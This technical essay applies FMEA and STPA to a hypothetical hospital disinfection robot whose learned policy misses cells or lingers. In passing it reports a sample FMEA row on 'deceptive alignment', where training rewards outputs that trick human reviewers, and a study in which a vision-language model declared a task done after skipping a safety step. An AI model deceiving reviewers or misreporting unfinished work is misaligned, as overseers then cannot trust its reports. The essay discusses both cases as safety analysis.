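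This is good evidence that a policy can cope with real motors and unfamiliar layouts, but weak evidence about a hospital, because the mower had almost exact position data and met no misleading reflections or poorly recognised curtains. Jonnarth and colleagues ran only brief tests with moving obstacles. They expect their conclusions to extend to real sensors, partly because the earlier policy had tolerated simulated noise.

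### Errors in perception and position

A lidar beam can pass through a glass door, so the map may show the floor behind it as open. The robot then keeps heading for cells it cannot enter. Dark floors cause the opposite problem. Many robots detect stairs by shining infrared light downwards and measuring the reflection. A black mat may reflect so little that the robot treats it as a drop and avoids it.

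Clutter can make a robot dwell too long and miss an area at the same spot. *Sistema de navegación de cobertura para vehículos no holonómicos* (2025), a Spanish-language paper on outdoor coverage, compares learned navigation with a conventional system. In one test, the researchers placed an obstacle that was not on the robot's map. Some planned stopping points lay inside or behind it, so the robot repeatedly tried to reach them and sometimes collided. It would spend a long time in front of such an obstacle and leave the area behind it uncovered. The robot also had difficulty at the edges of the map, especially in corners, which it failed to reach or was slow to leave.

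Localisation errors shift the treatment. Suppose the ward robot is about to treat a row of ten cells, numbered from the left, and its position estimate puts it in cell 1 when it is in cell 2. After it treats cell 10, at the right-hand wall, its map still shows one more cell to treat, so it stays there for another 30 seconds. Cell 1 receives nothing and cell 10 a double dose, but the log shows ten treated cells.

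Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg tested random errors in the robot's position, heading and lidar readings. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres for position, the total time to 99% coverage rose from 409 to 434 minutes. At the middle level it was 486 minutes, so the effect did not grow steadily with the noise. The tests are a poor guide to the effects of drift, which keeps pushing in one direction instead of largely cancelling out over time as random errors do. They also included the noise in training, which gave the policy a chance to adapt to it.

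### Updates that change behaviour

Retraining a policy on data from real sites, which manufacturers may do to improve it, can make it worse. In the mower experiments, the average time to 99% coverage rose from 8.3 to 10.9 minutes after 80,000 further training steps on the real machine, and it rose on all six maps. A mower with nine minutes of charge would have reached 99% coverage on average before the update but not after it.

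Jonnarth and colleagues think the policy lacked information it needed for the real machine. Its inputs did not include its recent actions, so it could not account for a turn command that was still taking effect. They trained another policy that received its last ten actions as input. After 60,000 steps of retraining, its average time to 99% fell from 10.3 to 10.2 minutes.

The results behind that average differed greatly between maps. The retrained policy was faster on two maps, slower on three and unchanged on one. In a hospital with a floor plan like one of the maps where it was slower, an update that looked like a small improvement would have made the robot slower. Early in this retraining, the time to reach 99% coverage became much longer while the time to reach 90% barely changed, so an acceptance test that stopped at 90% would have missed the problem.

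### Causes that hand-written planners share

Errors in perception and localisation affect any planner that relies on the robot's map. In the Spanish tests, the conventional navigation software, move_base, tended to get stuck at obstacles. The paper's planners recalculate a route only for uncovered areas at least as large as the robot's coverage radius, so smaller patches stay uncovered with or without a learned policy.

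Hand-written planners can also give up on distant or awkward areas. The patrol planner by Kachavarapu and colleagues stops adding viewpoints when coverage passes a set minimum, or when each new viewpoint adds too little. The robot then repeats the same loop, so its camera misses the same 4% to 6% of the floor on every patrol. By contrast, the hand-written planner in *TRACE* has an explicit rule for dead ends. If no suitable cell is available nearby but the area is incomplete, the robot takes the shortest path to the nearest uncovered cell next to the covered area. It would go to cell 60 however long the corridor was, provided the map showed a way there.

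A reviewer can read these rules, such as the patrol planner's minimum coverage, which is a number someone typed in. But the 69-second limit in the ward example appears nowhere in the software, so an engineer has to calculate it or find it by testing. The limit follows from the penalty, the discount factor and the free stop, and a trained policy may only approximate it.

Field records also suggest that learning is not to blame for every failure. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from about 450 deployments of Sentry, an underwater research robot. Two language models sorted the reports, and the researchers settled disagreements between the models. Hardware failures were the most common. The software category includes "behavioral failures", in which the code runs as expected but produces a poor outcome, for example because someone tuned a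 controller badly.

On one dive, Sentry flew a standard back-and-forth survey with a methane sensor attached to its recovery hook. The sensor caused uneven drag at higher speeds, and the survey lines wandered considerably, although the robot completed every planned altitude. To correct this, the operators flew later surveys more slowly. A floor scrubber with a badly mounted brush could produce the same kind of uneven coverage without any learned component.

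### Robots that finish the task but omit a step

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and chooses the next action in words. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model on simulated household tasks with safety requirements. Before any safety training, the model completed 65.6% of the tasks but only 3.1% safely. When the researchers had it check its own behaviour, it still completed only 7.1% safely.

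One task was to wipe a dirty plate and then put a peach from the fridge on it. Lee and colleagues trained one version of the model to prefer whole safe runs to whole unsafe ones. It put the peach on the dirty plate and declared the task done. Another version, trained to imitate safe runs, wiped the plate correctly but then kept repeating the command to place the peach and never finished. The first error resembles a missed cell in a run that the robot reports as complete, and the second resembles dwelling too long.

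The researchers attribute the omission partly to the training signal. Two complete runs differ in many actions, so comparing them does little to show that the missing wipe was the difference that mattered. Their method rewinds an unsafe run to the decision that caused the violation and trains the model on a safe and an unsafe action from that point. This raised safe completion to 28.1%, but overall completion was 59.4%, so the model still violated a safety requirement in more than half of the tasks it finished.

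## Failure mode and effects analysis applied to the two failures

A ward robot can skip a bedside table or linger in a corridor for many reasons, and its maker can't deal with all of them at once. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) helps by ranking the possible failures. The US armed forces formalised the method in 1949, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). Car industry bodies have since written much of the guidance on it.

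A team fills in the table. Teaching notes from Florida International University (2012) recommend five to seven people, including outside suppliers. For the ward robot, the team should include a nurse and a cleaner, because they know where the furniture ends up at night.

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the quality centre of the German car industry association, sets out seven steps. The team plans the analysis, divides the product into its parts, lists each part's functions, lists how each function can fail, rates the risks, improves the design and documents the result.

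### The table, column by column

Each row covers one failure. The first columns name the item, its function, the failure mode, its effect and its cause. Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain the analyst looks. For example, an overstay in one cell can cause a miss in another.

The team then gives three ratings, usually from 1 to 10:

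- Severity (S) rates the effect. A 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, and a 1 an effect that hardly anyone notices.
- Occurrence (O) rates how often the cause arises despite the prevention already in place.
- Detection (D) rates how likely the existing checks are to find the failure or its cause in time. This scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed.

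The risk priority number (RPN) is the product S × O × D and ranges from 1 to 1,000. The last columns list the team's chosen action, the person responsible, the deadline and the ratings after the action.

"In time" can mean before the product is released or before a failure in use causes harm. The FMEA standard J1739 (SAE International, 2021) adds a supplement on monitoring and system response, which suits a robot that works alone at night. In the example below, D rates the chance that someone discovers the failure before the ward opens.

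Suppose someone leaves a linen trolley in a gap that the robot's map shows as free. The robot approaches, backs off and approaches again. It spends 300 seconds in one corridor cell, so nine other cells go untreated. The policy happens to treat the bedside cells first, so all nine are in the corridor, where nobody relies on the disinfection.

In another ward, a polished steel cabinet reflects the lidar beam and shifts the robot's position estimate by one cell. The robot treats cell 41 twice and logs the second stay as cell 42. Nobody moves the cabinet, so the error recurs every night.

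The ratings in the table are constructed, like the robot.

| Column | Dwelling too long | Repeated miss |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Treat a cell for 30 seconds, then leave | Treat all 60 cells on the list |
| Failure mode | Robot stays 300 seconds in one corridor cell | Cell 42 gets 0 of its 30 seconds, night after night |
| Effect | Nine corridor cells go untreated, and a cleaner has extra work | Microbes survive on a bedside table that staff take for disinfected, and a patient may catch a fatal infection |
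| Severity | 3 | 9 |
| Cause | A trolley blocks a gap, and the policy keeps trying to get through | A cabinet shifts the position estimate |
| Prevention in place | Staff are supposed to clear the floor | The installer checks the map once |
| Occurrence | 6 | 2 |
| Detection in place | A supervisor looks through the log on some mornings | Software compares the log with the list of 60 cells |
| Detection | 5 | 10 |
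| RPN | 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 | 9 × 2 × 10 = 180 |
| Action | None for now | Put UV-C test strips on the bedside tables on some nights |
| RPN after the action | 90 | 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 |

The severity of 3 matches a scale from Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, where 2 and 3 mean a slight annoyance to the customer. But this rating depends on the order in which the policy treats the cells. An update could unintentionally change that order, and the nine lost cells could then be bedside cells. The row would then need a severity of 9, and its RPN would rise to 270.

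The occurrence rating of 2 for the miss also needs a note saying that it assumes few wards contain such a cabinet. In a ward with one, the miss happens every night, and an FMEA for that ward alone would need a 10. This is less of a problem for random motor faults, because a failed motor is usually repaired or replaced by the next day.

### Why a miss logged as done is hard to detect

The check in the right-hand column looks sensible. It reveals the miss behind the drawn curtain from the earlier example, and that miss might get a detection rating of 2.

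Checking the log fails for the cabinet because the log contains all 60 cells. The same wrong position estimate steers the robot and labels the log entries, so any check that uses only the log repeats the error. The staff cannot spot the miss by eye either. A second program that read the log more carefully would not justify a detection rating better than 10.

The test strips do justify one, because they work independently of the log. The table shows a 5 because staff put them out only on some nights. Severity stays at 9 throughout. Barsalou explains that better prevention or detection doesn't make the effect less severe, and that lowering severity usually takes a change of concept. For the ward, that could be a rule that a cleaner wipes every bedside table by hand, regardless of what the robot does.

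*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a more extreme example in its sample FMEA row for an AI system. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", caused by training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The chance of detection is "extremely low" by definition, since the deception is not obvious. In both rows, the reassuring evidence comes from the system that has failed, although the ward robot isn't deceiving anyone.

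### Two failures with an RPN of 90

With the test strips in place, both failures have an RPN of 90. Ranking by RPN therefore gives a team no reason to start with the bedside table, even though that failure may kill a patient and the other gives a cleaner some extra work. If a customer demands action only at an RPN of 100 or more, the team can leave both alone. Barsalou says some customers do set such thresholds, though FMEA guidance advises against them.

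According to Quality Digest (2020), older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. That rule would apply to the bedside table failure only if the team had rated its severity 9 rather than 8.

The deeper problem is that the ratings are ordinal ranks. Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, list treating these ranks as numeric quantities as one of the method's weaknesses. A failure with an occurrence rating of 6 happens more often than one rated 2, but not necessarily three times as often, so the product of the ratings has no clear unit. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

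Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) show in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* that 88% of the numbers on the RPN's 1,000-point scale can't be produced by any combination of scores. Some values, such as 60, 72 and 120, can each arise from 24 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if both are 1.

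One alternative is to add the ratings. This makes sense if each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by a constant factor, because the ratings then act as logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the quantities. IEC 60812, the international FMEA standard, included this version in 2018. The sum separates the two ward failures, at 16 for the miss and 14 for the overstay. But it doesn't separate a pair from Quality Digest, where the ratings 10, 8, 3 describe a failure that can kill and 3, 8, 10 describe a minor annoyance. Both have a product of 240 and a sum of 21. Ciani and colleagues conclude that every alternative they compared has drawbacks, and that a scale with five levels is often enough.

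### Action Priority

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008), an American car industry association, suggested that companies should not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk. In 2019 AIAG and the German association VDA published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with Action Priority (AP). SAE's J1739 now offers AP as well.

The team looks up its three ratings in the AP table, which gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. High means the team must improve prevention or detection, or write down why the present measures are enough. Medium means it should do one of these, and Low means it may. The following entries come from Barsalou, who prints the whole table as a matrix.

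| S, O, D | In the ward | RPN | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 10 | Miss, with only the log check | 180 | High |
| 9, 2, 5 | Miss, with test strips on some nights | 90 | Medium |
| 9, 2, 4 | Miss, with slightly better detection | 72 | Low |
| 9, 1, 10 | Miss that the team believes cannot happen | 90 | Low |
| 3, 6, 5 | Overstay that costs nine corridor cells | 90 | Low |

AP correctly ranks the bedside table above the corridor. But the third and fourth rows are troubling, because a one-point improvement in detection lowers a possibly fatal failure from Medium to Low, and an occurrence rating of 1 makes every failure Low, however severe or hard to detect. The occurrence rule is defensible for a plug that cannot be inserted the wrong way round, but it is hard to see what would justify a 1 for a learned policy. If a team gives a 1 too easily, the severity and detection ratings in that row will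 no longer affect its priority.

Barsalou tested how much work AP saves by simulating 10,000 sets of ratings. Of these, 5,141 needed action under an RPN threshold of 100, while only 3,199 had a High AP. The threshold would have missed 249 of the High AP sets because their RPN was below 100. Acting on Medium AP as well would take about as much work as using RPN. The simulation made every rating from 1 to 10 equally common, which is not true of any real product, so the savings for a ward robot could be quite different.

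AP ranks actions and does not measure risk. AIAG (2020) adds in its corrections to the handbook that if the team takes no action, the risk does not change and the AP does not fall. An early printing was less clear about this.

### Rating a building for a telepresence robot

FMEA teams usually list the parts of a product. Ng, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments*, listed the parts of a building instead, such as doors, furniture, cables and gaps between pillars. They drove a Double 3, a two-wheeled robot with a screen for remote visitors, around four areas of a Singapore university. A person picked each destination, and the robot navigated there on its own.

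In three diagnostic tests, the robot covered as much of the floor as possible in zigzags or spirals. In two task-based tests, the operator used it for a realistic task, such as joining a discussion and then returning to the charger. The researchers rated each failure from 1 to 5 on the three scales, so the RPN could reach 125. Their severity scale covers harm to people, the robot and the building. For occurrence, they divided the number of failures by the number of times the robot had encountered the object, and a ratio above 0.875 scored 5.

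Furniture that the robot's sensors could not detect properly contributed to 25 of the 65 failures. Nine of those 25 involved office chairs, whose thin legs trapped the wheels or sent the robot off course. The highest risk priority number (RPN), 75, went to a fall. The robot had just begun to balance on its own near a table when its self-balancing conflicted with its obstacle detection and it fell flat, and a dropped connection made the situation worse.

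Several failures resemble dwelling too long. The operator's screen showed some narrow passages as open, but when the robot got there, its sensors detected obstacles on both sides and it went into a loop of approaching and avoiding. In one gap between a pillar and a glass parapet, it got completely stuck and someone had to rescue it. A cleaning robot stuck in the same gap would have left the floor beyond it uncleaned.

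The ratings for that gap depend heavily on how the scales are defined. Ng and colleagues gave it 2 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detection, an RPN of 40. On their scale, a severity of 2 means that the robot can still complete its task, but a robot waiting to be rescued cannot. Level 4 covers robots that have to stop, but it also assumes damage, and this robot was undamaged. A severity of 4 would have raised the RPN to 80, above that of the fall. The occurrence rating of 5 is also odd, because the researchers call the failure unlikely in normal use. Their formula counts failures per encounter, although hardly anyone would send the robot into that gap.

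The study also shows the RPN's main weakness, which is that a severe failure can get a low score. The robot once fell onto a staircase, a failure with a severity score of 5, the highest possible. Its drop sensors worked most of the time, so the occurrence and detection scores were low, and so was the RPN. Ng and colleagues still discussed the fall because they separately reviewed every failure that scored 5 on any scale. A ward team could easily do the same.

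Of the two kinds of test, only the task-based one revealed that a remote user could not find the charging point, a problem unrelated to how well the robot drives. For a disinfection robot, this suggests testing the whole night's routine, including who reads the log, as well as the driving.

The analysis is limited because the researchers did all the rating themselves, without the facility staff who would normally take part in industry, and because they used only one type of robot, operated by people who already knew it. The recommendations are still practical, such as leaving about 10 centimetres of free space on each side of the robot.

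### From ratings to a risk map

Some of the same researchers then built FMEA into a route planner. In *FMEA-Based Coverage-Path-Planning Strategy for Floor-Cleaning Robots*, Wijegunawardana, Samarakoon and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap cleaning robot to avoid hazards that its sensors cannot detect. Someone inspects the site and marks the hazards on a grid map. The planner then computes a risk for every cell and plans the route before the robot sets off.

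The paper sorts the causes of failure into four classes: obstacles that a lidar can detect, such as walls and chairs (C1); transparent obstacles, such as glass doors (C2); uneven floor, such as cable covers (C3); and sudden changes of level, such as stairs (C4). The four failure modes are veering off course, getting stuck in place, rolling over, and bouncing back after a collision. Each mode can lead to any of five effects, which the researchers rated for severity by the damage and the human help required.

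The risk factor RF of a cell combines all of this:

RF = Σₖ Sₖ · Σⱼ P(Fⱼ, Eₖ) · Σᵢ P(Hᵢ, Fⱼ) · 2Dᵢ / (20 + dᵢ)

The innermost sum runs over the hazards on the map. Dᵢ is the detection rating of hazard i, and dᵢ is its distance from the cell, so a hazard adds more risk if it is hard to detect and less if it is far away. P(Hᵢ, Fⱼ) links the hazard to failure mode j, P(Fⱼ, Eₖ) links that mode to effect k, and Sₖ is the severity of the effect. A standard FMEA lists failure modes in separate rows, whereas this formula adds up their risks for each cell.

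Before the other factors are applied, a hazard with a detection rating of 4 contributes 0.4 in its own cell, 0.32 at a distance of 5 and 0.2 at a distance of 20. If distances are in grid cells, this decline is slow enough that every hazard keeps more than half its peak influence across the whole of the largest test site, which measured 12 by 12 cells.

The occurrence terms also differ from those in an ordinary FMEA. For each failure mode, the values for the four cause classes must add up to 1, so they describe each class's share of the blame for, say, getting stuck, not how often a robot near a glass door gets stuck. The result can rank the cells of a floor but can't give a failure rate per run.

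The paper's text labels rough terrain C3 and level changes C4, but its table reverses them. Since the formula takes its ratings by class, anyone reusing the method who mixes the two numberings would give a staircase the ratings for a cable cover.

The planner scores each cell by its distance from the end point and subtracts up to 50 points for risk. A straight step counts for 15 points, so the maximum risk penalty equals about three straight steps. If a cable cover divides the floor in two, the planner lets the robot cross at the least risky point.

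Wijegunawardana and colleagues compared this with a conventional planner that considers only solid obstacles. They used maps of three sites, with cells half a metre wide to match the robot.

| Site | Grid | Reduction in cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Near a staircase | 11 × 11 | 3.35% |
| In front of an auditorium | 12 × 12 | 23.77% |
| Third site | 6 × 6 | 16.94% |

They suggest that the method works best in larger places with more hazards. The number of hazards may well matter, since the auditorium site had the most. Size is a weaker explanation, because the method worked much better at the smallest site than at the staircase site, which has more than three times as many cells.

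Part of the reduction in cumulative risk comes from leaving floor uncovered. The planner treats the riskiest 15% of cells as obstacles if the map contains level changes, and the riskiest 3% otherwise. On the 11-by-11 grid, 15% is about 18 cells, or 4.5 square metres, though some of these may be hazards that no planner would enter. Cumulative risk is a sum over the cells the robot visits, so every omitted cell lowers it. The comparison covered cumulative risk, visits to cells at each level of risk and the total number of visits, but not the share of the floor that the robot cleaned.

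The percentages are also relative to the site, so some cells are always in the top 3%, even in a room with nothing worse than a few chairs.

The test with the real robot at the third site is more persuasive, even though this was a single small site. The conventional route took the robot sideways over a cable cover, where it got stuck. People had to free it several times, it lost track of its position, and it drove over the level change. On the new route, it crossed the cable cover once and finished without help.

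The researchers left out moving people, animals and other robots, as well as changes in light and humidity, because these are too uncertain. That is reasonable for a planner that works from a fixed map, but the risk map would omit the linen trolley in the ward example and the cleaner who walks in while the lamp is on.

A more basic problem for a hospital is that all the severities in the formula concern the robot and its need for help, and none concerns a patient. If a bedside table stands next to a ramp, the planner could drop the table's cell to protect the robot, and this would count as an improvement. A hospital version would need a second severity, for leaving the cell untreated, to weigh against the first. Staff would also have to clean the dropped cells by hand.

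### A learned policy has no parts to list

Many engineers would object that this analysis doesn't cover the learned policy. Younus and colleagues describe the IEC 60812 approach as starting with the components and tracing the effects of each failure upwards. This works well for the ward robot's lamp, motors and lidar. But the policy is a large set of numbers produced by training, and no single number is responsible for the robot's behaviour at cell 42. An analyst therefore can't list one number being too low as the cause and expect anyone to rate it. Younus and colleagues also report that FMEA becomes speculative for new technology, because there is no history of failures.

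Analysts usually respond by listing functions instead of parts. The VDA's seven steps already place function analysis before failure analysis, and Younus and colleagues note that a failure mode is often a deviation from expected behaviour in which nothing is structurally broken. In the ward, the policy has to choose the next cell, stay until the dose is complete, leave, and end the run only when the list is finished. An observer can check each of these functions in a simulation without understanding the numbers inside the policy.

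Robot researchers already record failures in roughly this way. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that they report the kinds of failure and how often each occurs. In its example, six policies learned to handle a bowl from identical data. One missed the bowl 9 times, and three never missed it. An FMEA row therefore applies to only one trained version of a policy, and a team can't reuse its ratings for the next version just because both learned from the same data.

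*RoboCoEvo* (2026) separates how often a failure mode occurs from how often the policy recovers without help. If the ward policy leaves a cell too early in 20 of 100 runs but comes back to finish it in 15 of them, the failure occurs in 20% of runs, but only 5% end with an untreated cell. Anyone assigning a single occurrence rating would have to specify which of these rates it refers to.

Lists of behaviours can have gaps, however. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for two kinds of failure: erratic behaviour, where the pattern of the policy's actions changes abnormally over time, and lack of progress on the task. It states that these two kinds may not be exhaustive. Dwelling too long fits the second quite well, but a robot that moves smoothly through the ward, treats 59 cells and skips the same one every night would be hard to place in either.

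I think the reply succeeds for the failure mode and effect columns but only partly for the cause and action columns. If a motor overheats, the team can specify a better motor and re-rate one row. If a policy leaves cells too early, the action is often to retrain it, and retraining can change any of its behaviours. The mower policy, for example, became slower on all six maps after further training. After each retraining, the team therefore has to recheck every row that concerns the policy, including those that looked fine.

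### Proposals for FMEA of AI systems

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures into four levels. At the first level, a technical component fails, for example when furniture looks unlike a detector's training images. At the second, the loop of sensing, deciding and acting fails even though each output looks plausible. Their examples include skipped checks and endless retries, which would cover the robot in front of the trolley. At the third, the system does something it isn't permitted to do, such as running the lamp in a ward that is not on the schedule. The fourth concerns networks of systems and how people govern them. A hospital that cuts back on manual cleaning without telling the manufacturer would probably belong there.

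Their summary table lists typical causes, signals and controls for each failure mode. One signal of a shift in operating conditions is an error on "sentinel" cases, a fixed set that engineers keep testing. The ward team could keep two simulated nights, one with a drawn curtain and one with the steel cabinet, and test every new policy version on both. Pan and colleagues also treat retraining as a repair that needs new evidence of success, since results for the old configuration may no longer hold.

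The summary table has no columns for severity, occurrence and detection ratings, so it is more useful for finding failures than for ranking them. Elsewhere, Pan and colleagues, much like Ertle and colleagues, multiply probability by expected severity, but warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average severity would hide those few, much as the RPN hides the bedside table.

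The proposal has not yet been tested directly. Its three case studies demonstrate statistical methods for failure data, and cover self-driving cars on public roads, a stress test of an image classifier and the spread of perception errors. None compares a team that used AI-FMEA with one that did not, so we don't know whether the four levels would have led anyone to consider the steel cabinet before a patient fell ill.

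## STPA applied to the two failures

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses and works back to the commands that could lead to them, whereas an FMEA team starts with the ways a robot can fail and traces the effects of each. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STPA for complex systems, where accidents can happen even when every part works.

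The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Such signals were normal for these sensors, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The ward robot next to the steel cabinet has a similar problem. Its lidar, policy and lamp all work, yet cell 42 stays untreated.

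STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions and then explains them with loss scenarios. Each step also produces safety constraints, conditions that the robot, its software or the staff must meet.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss can be anything that stakeholders are unwilling to accept, including property damage or a failed task. The hospital and the manufacturer might agree on four losses for the ward: a patient catches an infection, UV-C light injures someone, equipment is damaged, or the ward opens late.

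A hazard is again a state of the whole system, but STPA assumes the worst conditions around it, for example that the next patient has a weak immune system. The hazard should be a state that designers or staff can prevent, and its description should not name a cause. "A cabinet misleads the lidar" would be a poor choice, because an analyst who starts there may never think of the drawn curtain. The ward's hazards could be:

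- **Untreated surface:** a patient uses a bed although a listed surface around it has received neither its UV-C dose nor a wipe by hand.
- **Person in the light:** someone is in the ward while the lamp is on.
- **Overexposed equipment:** a device receives more UV-C than it can tolerate.
- **Late ward:** the robot is still working when the ward is due to open.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Lesage found that such short lists tend to be abstract and hard to relate to safety constraints (*Considering human/machine interactions*, University of York guidance on robots that work beside people). The untreated-surface hazard avoids this problem because it refers to a fixed list of surfaces and a measurable dose.

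The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. The untreated-surface hazard gives the constraint proposed earlier, that no patient gets a bed before the robot or a cleaner has treated the surfaces around it. A further constraint applies when prevention fails. If a surface misses its dose, staff must find out before the ward opens. Neither constraint specifies test strips or sensors, because choosing a solution this early could rule out a better one.

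### Who controls what

A control structure shows the system as a set of loops in which commands go down and feedback comes up. The ward's control structure has four levels.

The night staff are at the top of the control structure. They clear the floor, start the run and can stop it. In the morning, they decide which surfaces still need a wipe and whether patients can use the beds. They get their feedback from the run report.

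The report comes from the fleet software, which manages the hospital's robots. The software sends each robot a map, the list of 60 cells and a version of the policy, and receives a log of treated cells and any fault messages.

The learned policy is one level down. Its commands are "move to this cell", "treat" and "end the run". Its inputs are the estimated position, the battery charge and a map of the cells already treated.

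The wheels and lamp at the bottom carry out these commands. Wheel sensors and the lidar provide data for the position estimate, and a circuit reports whether the lamp is on.

Every controller has a control algorithm, which chooses its commands, and a process model, which holds its information about the state of the system. The policy's trained numbers are its control algorithm, and the map of treated cells is a large part of its process model. A human cleaner's control algorithm is her training and routine, and her process model includes which surfaces she thinks are clean. Lesage treats people the same way. One unsafe action in his analysis is failing to train an operator, for example because nobody noticed that a new starter needed training.

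Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the control structure can by itself expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. In the ward, the lamp shines on the bedside table, but nothing measures the light that reaches it, so the policy, the fleet software and the night staff must all infer the dose from the robot's position and a timer.

### Unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it; give it when it leads to a hazard; give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last applies only to commands that have a duration. The table lists some of the policy's unsafe control actions.

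| Type | What the policy does | Result | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not command "move to cell 42" while the cell is below its dose and the battery has charge | A miss, or a repeated miss if it happens on several nights | Untreated surface |
| Provided | Commands "treat" while a person is in the ward | Exposure to UV-C | Person in the light |
| Provided | Commands "end the run" while listed cells are below their dose | A miss | Untreated surface |
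| Too late | Commands "move to cell 42" when the battery is too low for a full dose | An underdose | Untreated surface |
| Applied too long | Continues "treat" in one cell beyond 60 seconds while other cells need time | Dwelling too long | Untreated surface, late ward |
| Stopped too soon | Stops "treat" before the surfaces in the cell have received 30 mJ/cm² | An underdose | Untreated surface |

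The policy makes a new choice every second, so "treat" is a continuous command only if the analyst counts an unbroken series of "stay" choices as one command. Otherwise, dwelling too long is a "move to the next cell" command given too late. Leveson and Thomas show with an aircraft brake example that both descriptions capture the same problem, so it doesn't matter much which one the analyst picks.

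More importantly, each row gives the true state of the ward. Writing "The policy skips cell 42 because its map shows the cell as treated" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and an analyst could then overlook others, such as a reward that makes a distant cell not worth the trip. The last row gives a dose instead of a time because a timer would not show that the lamp had faded.

STPA is a worst-case method, so the table links the overstay to an untreated surface, although the overstay's severity was only 3 in the FMEA example. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard already exists, so using the test strips would not remove any row from the table.

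Reversing the rows gives constraints on the policy. It must go to every listed cell that is below its dose while the battery allows, it must not stop treating a cell before the dose is complete, and it must leave after 60 seconds if other cells need time. The last two conflict when the lamp has lost more than half its strength, because a full dose then takes longer than 60 seconds. The designer has to decide what the robot should do in that case, which could be to leave on time and report the cell as missed.

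### A cell marked as treated because it was on the path

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action happens, or why the robot fails to carry out a safe command. In the first row of the table, the policy does not send the robot to cell 42.

Suppose the robot's software keeps a planned path for the night. Each cell that the policy chooses gets a 30-second slot, starting when the robot is due to arrive. At the end of the slot, the software marks the cell as treated. The designers saw no need to check that the robot had arrived, because in their simulation it always did.

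In the real ward, a visitor's chair blocks the way to cell 42. The policy commands "move to cell 42", but the robot stops at the chair and spends the slot in cell 41 with its lamp on. The software marks cell 42 as treated. The battery still has enough charge to treat cell 42 if the robot skips a corridor cell, but the policy does not send the robot back because its map shows cell 42 as already treated.

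Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a control algorithm proceeds as if an earlier command had succeeded. The flaw is especially likely when no feedback shows whether the command succeeded. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brake does not engage because its software treats an earlier braking command as having already worked.

The error then moves up the control structure. The fleet software compares the marks with its fixed list, finds 60 out of 60 and reports a complete run. The night staff have seen the same message on many mornings. Nobody has told them that "complete" means only that every slot on the path has ended, not that anyone measured the dose. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, suggests asking here, among other things, what people believe about the system and how they came to believe it. The staff believe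 that the bedside table is disinfected, so they skip the wipe and a patient gets the bed. The chair is back in its usual place the next evening, and the robot misses the cell again.

The patient would have been safe without the chair. A mark based on the robot's measured position would have revealed the gap, and a routine wipe would have made the miss harmless. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors, such as "no dose sensor", in place of scenarios because such a list would hide how these conditions combine.

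Two constraints follow. The software must mark a cell as treated only when evidence beyond the plan shows that the cell's surfaces received their dose. The report must separate measured doses from assumed ones so that staff know which surfaces to wipe. Checking the robot's position would reveal the problem with the chair but not the one with the steel cabinet, because the cabinet makes the position estimate itself wrong. Measuring the light at the bedside table would reveal both.

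The chair example also shows why analysts have to look at safe commands as well as unsafe ones. The first "move to cell 42" was correct, but the robot failed to carry it out. By contrast, when a drawn curtain removes the cell from the map, the policy never gives the command.

Berger finds the handbook rather vague about how to identify loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for them, similar to the fixed form of an unsafe control action. The structure is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps.

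### Including the training process

Some causes lie outside the ward. One is the earlier reward that made the policy skip a distant last cell. The designer wrote that reward months before the first run, but the ward's control structure doesn't include the designer.

This omission is common. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and finds that only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. It proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing the data or simulation and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. An incomplete reward function then counts as an unsafe control action by the developer.

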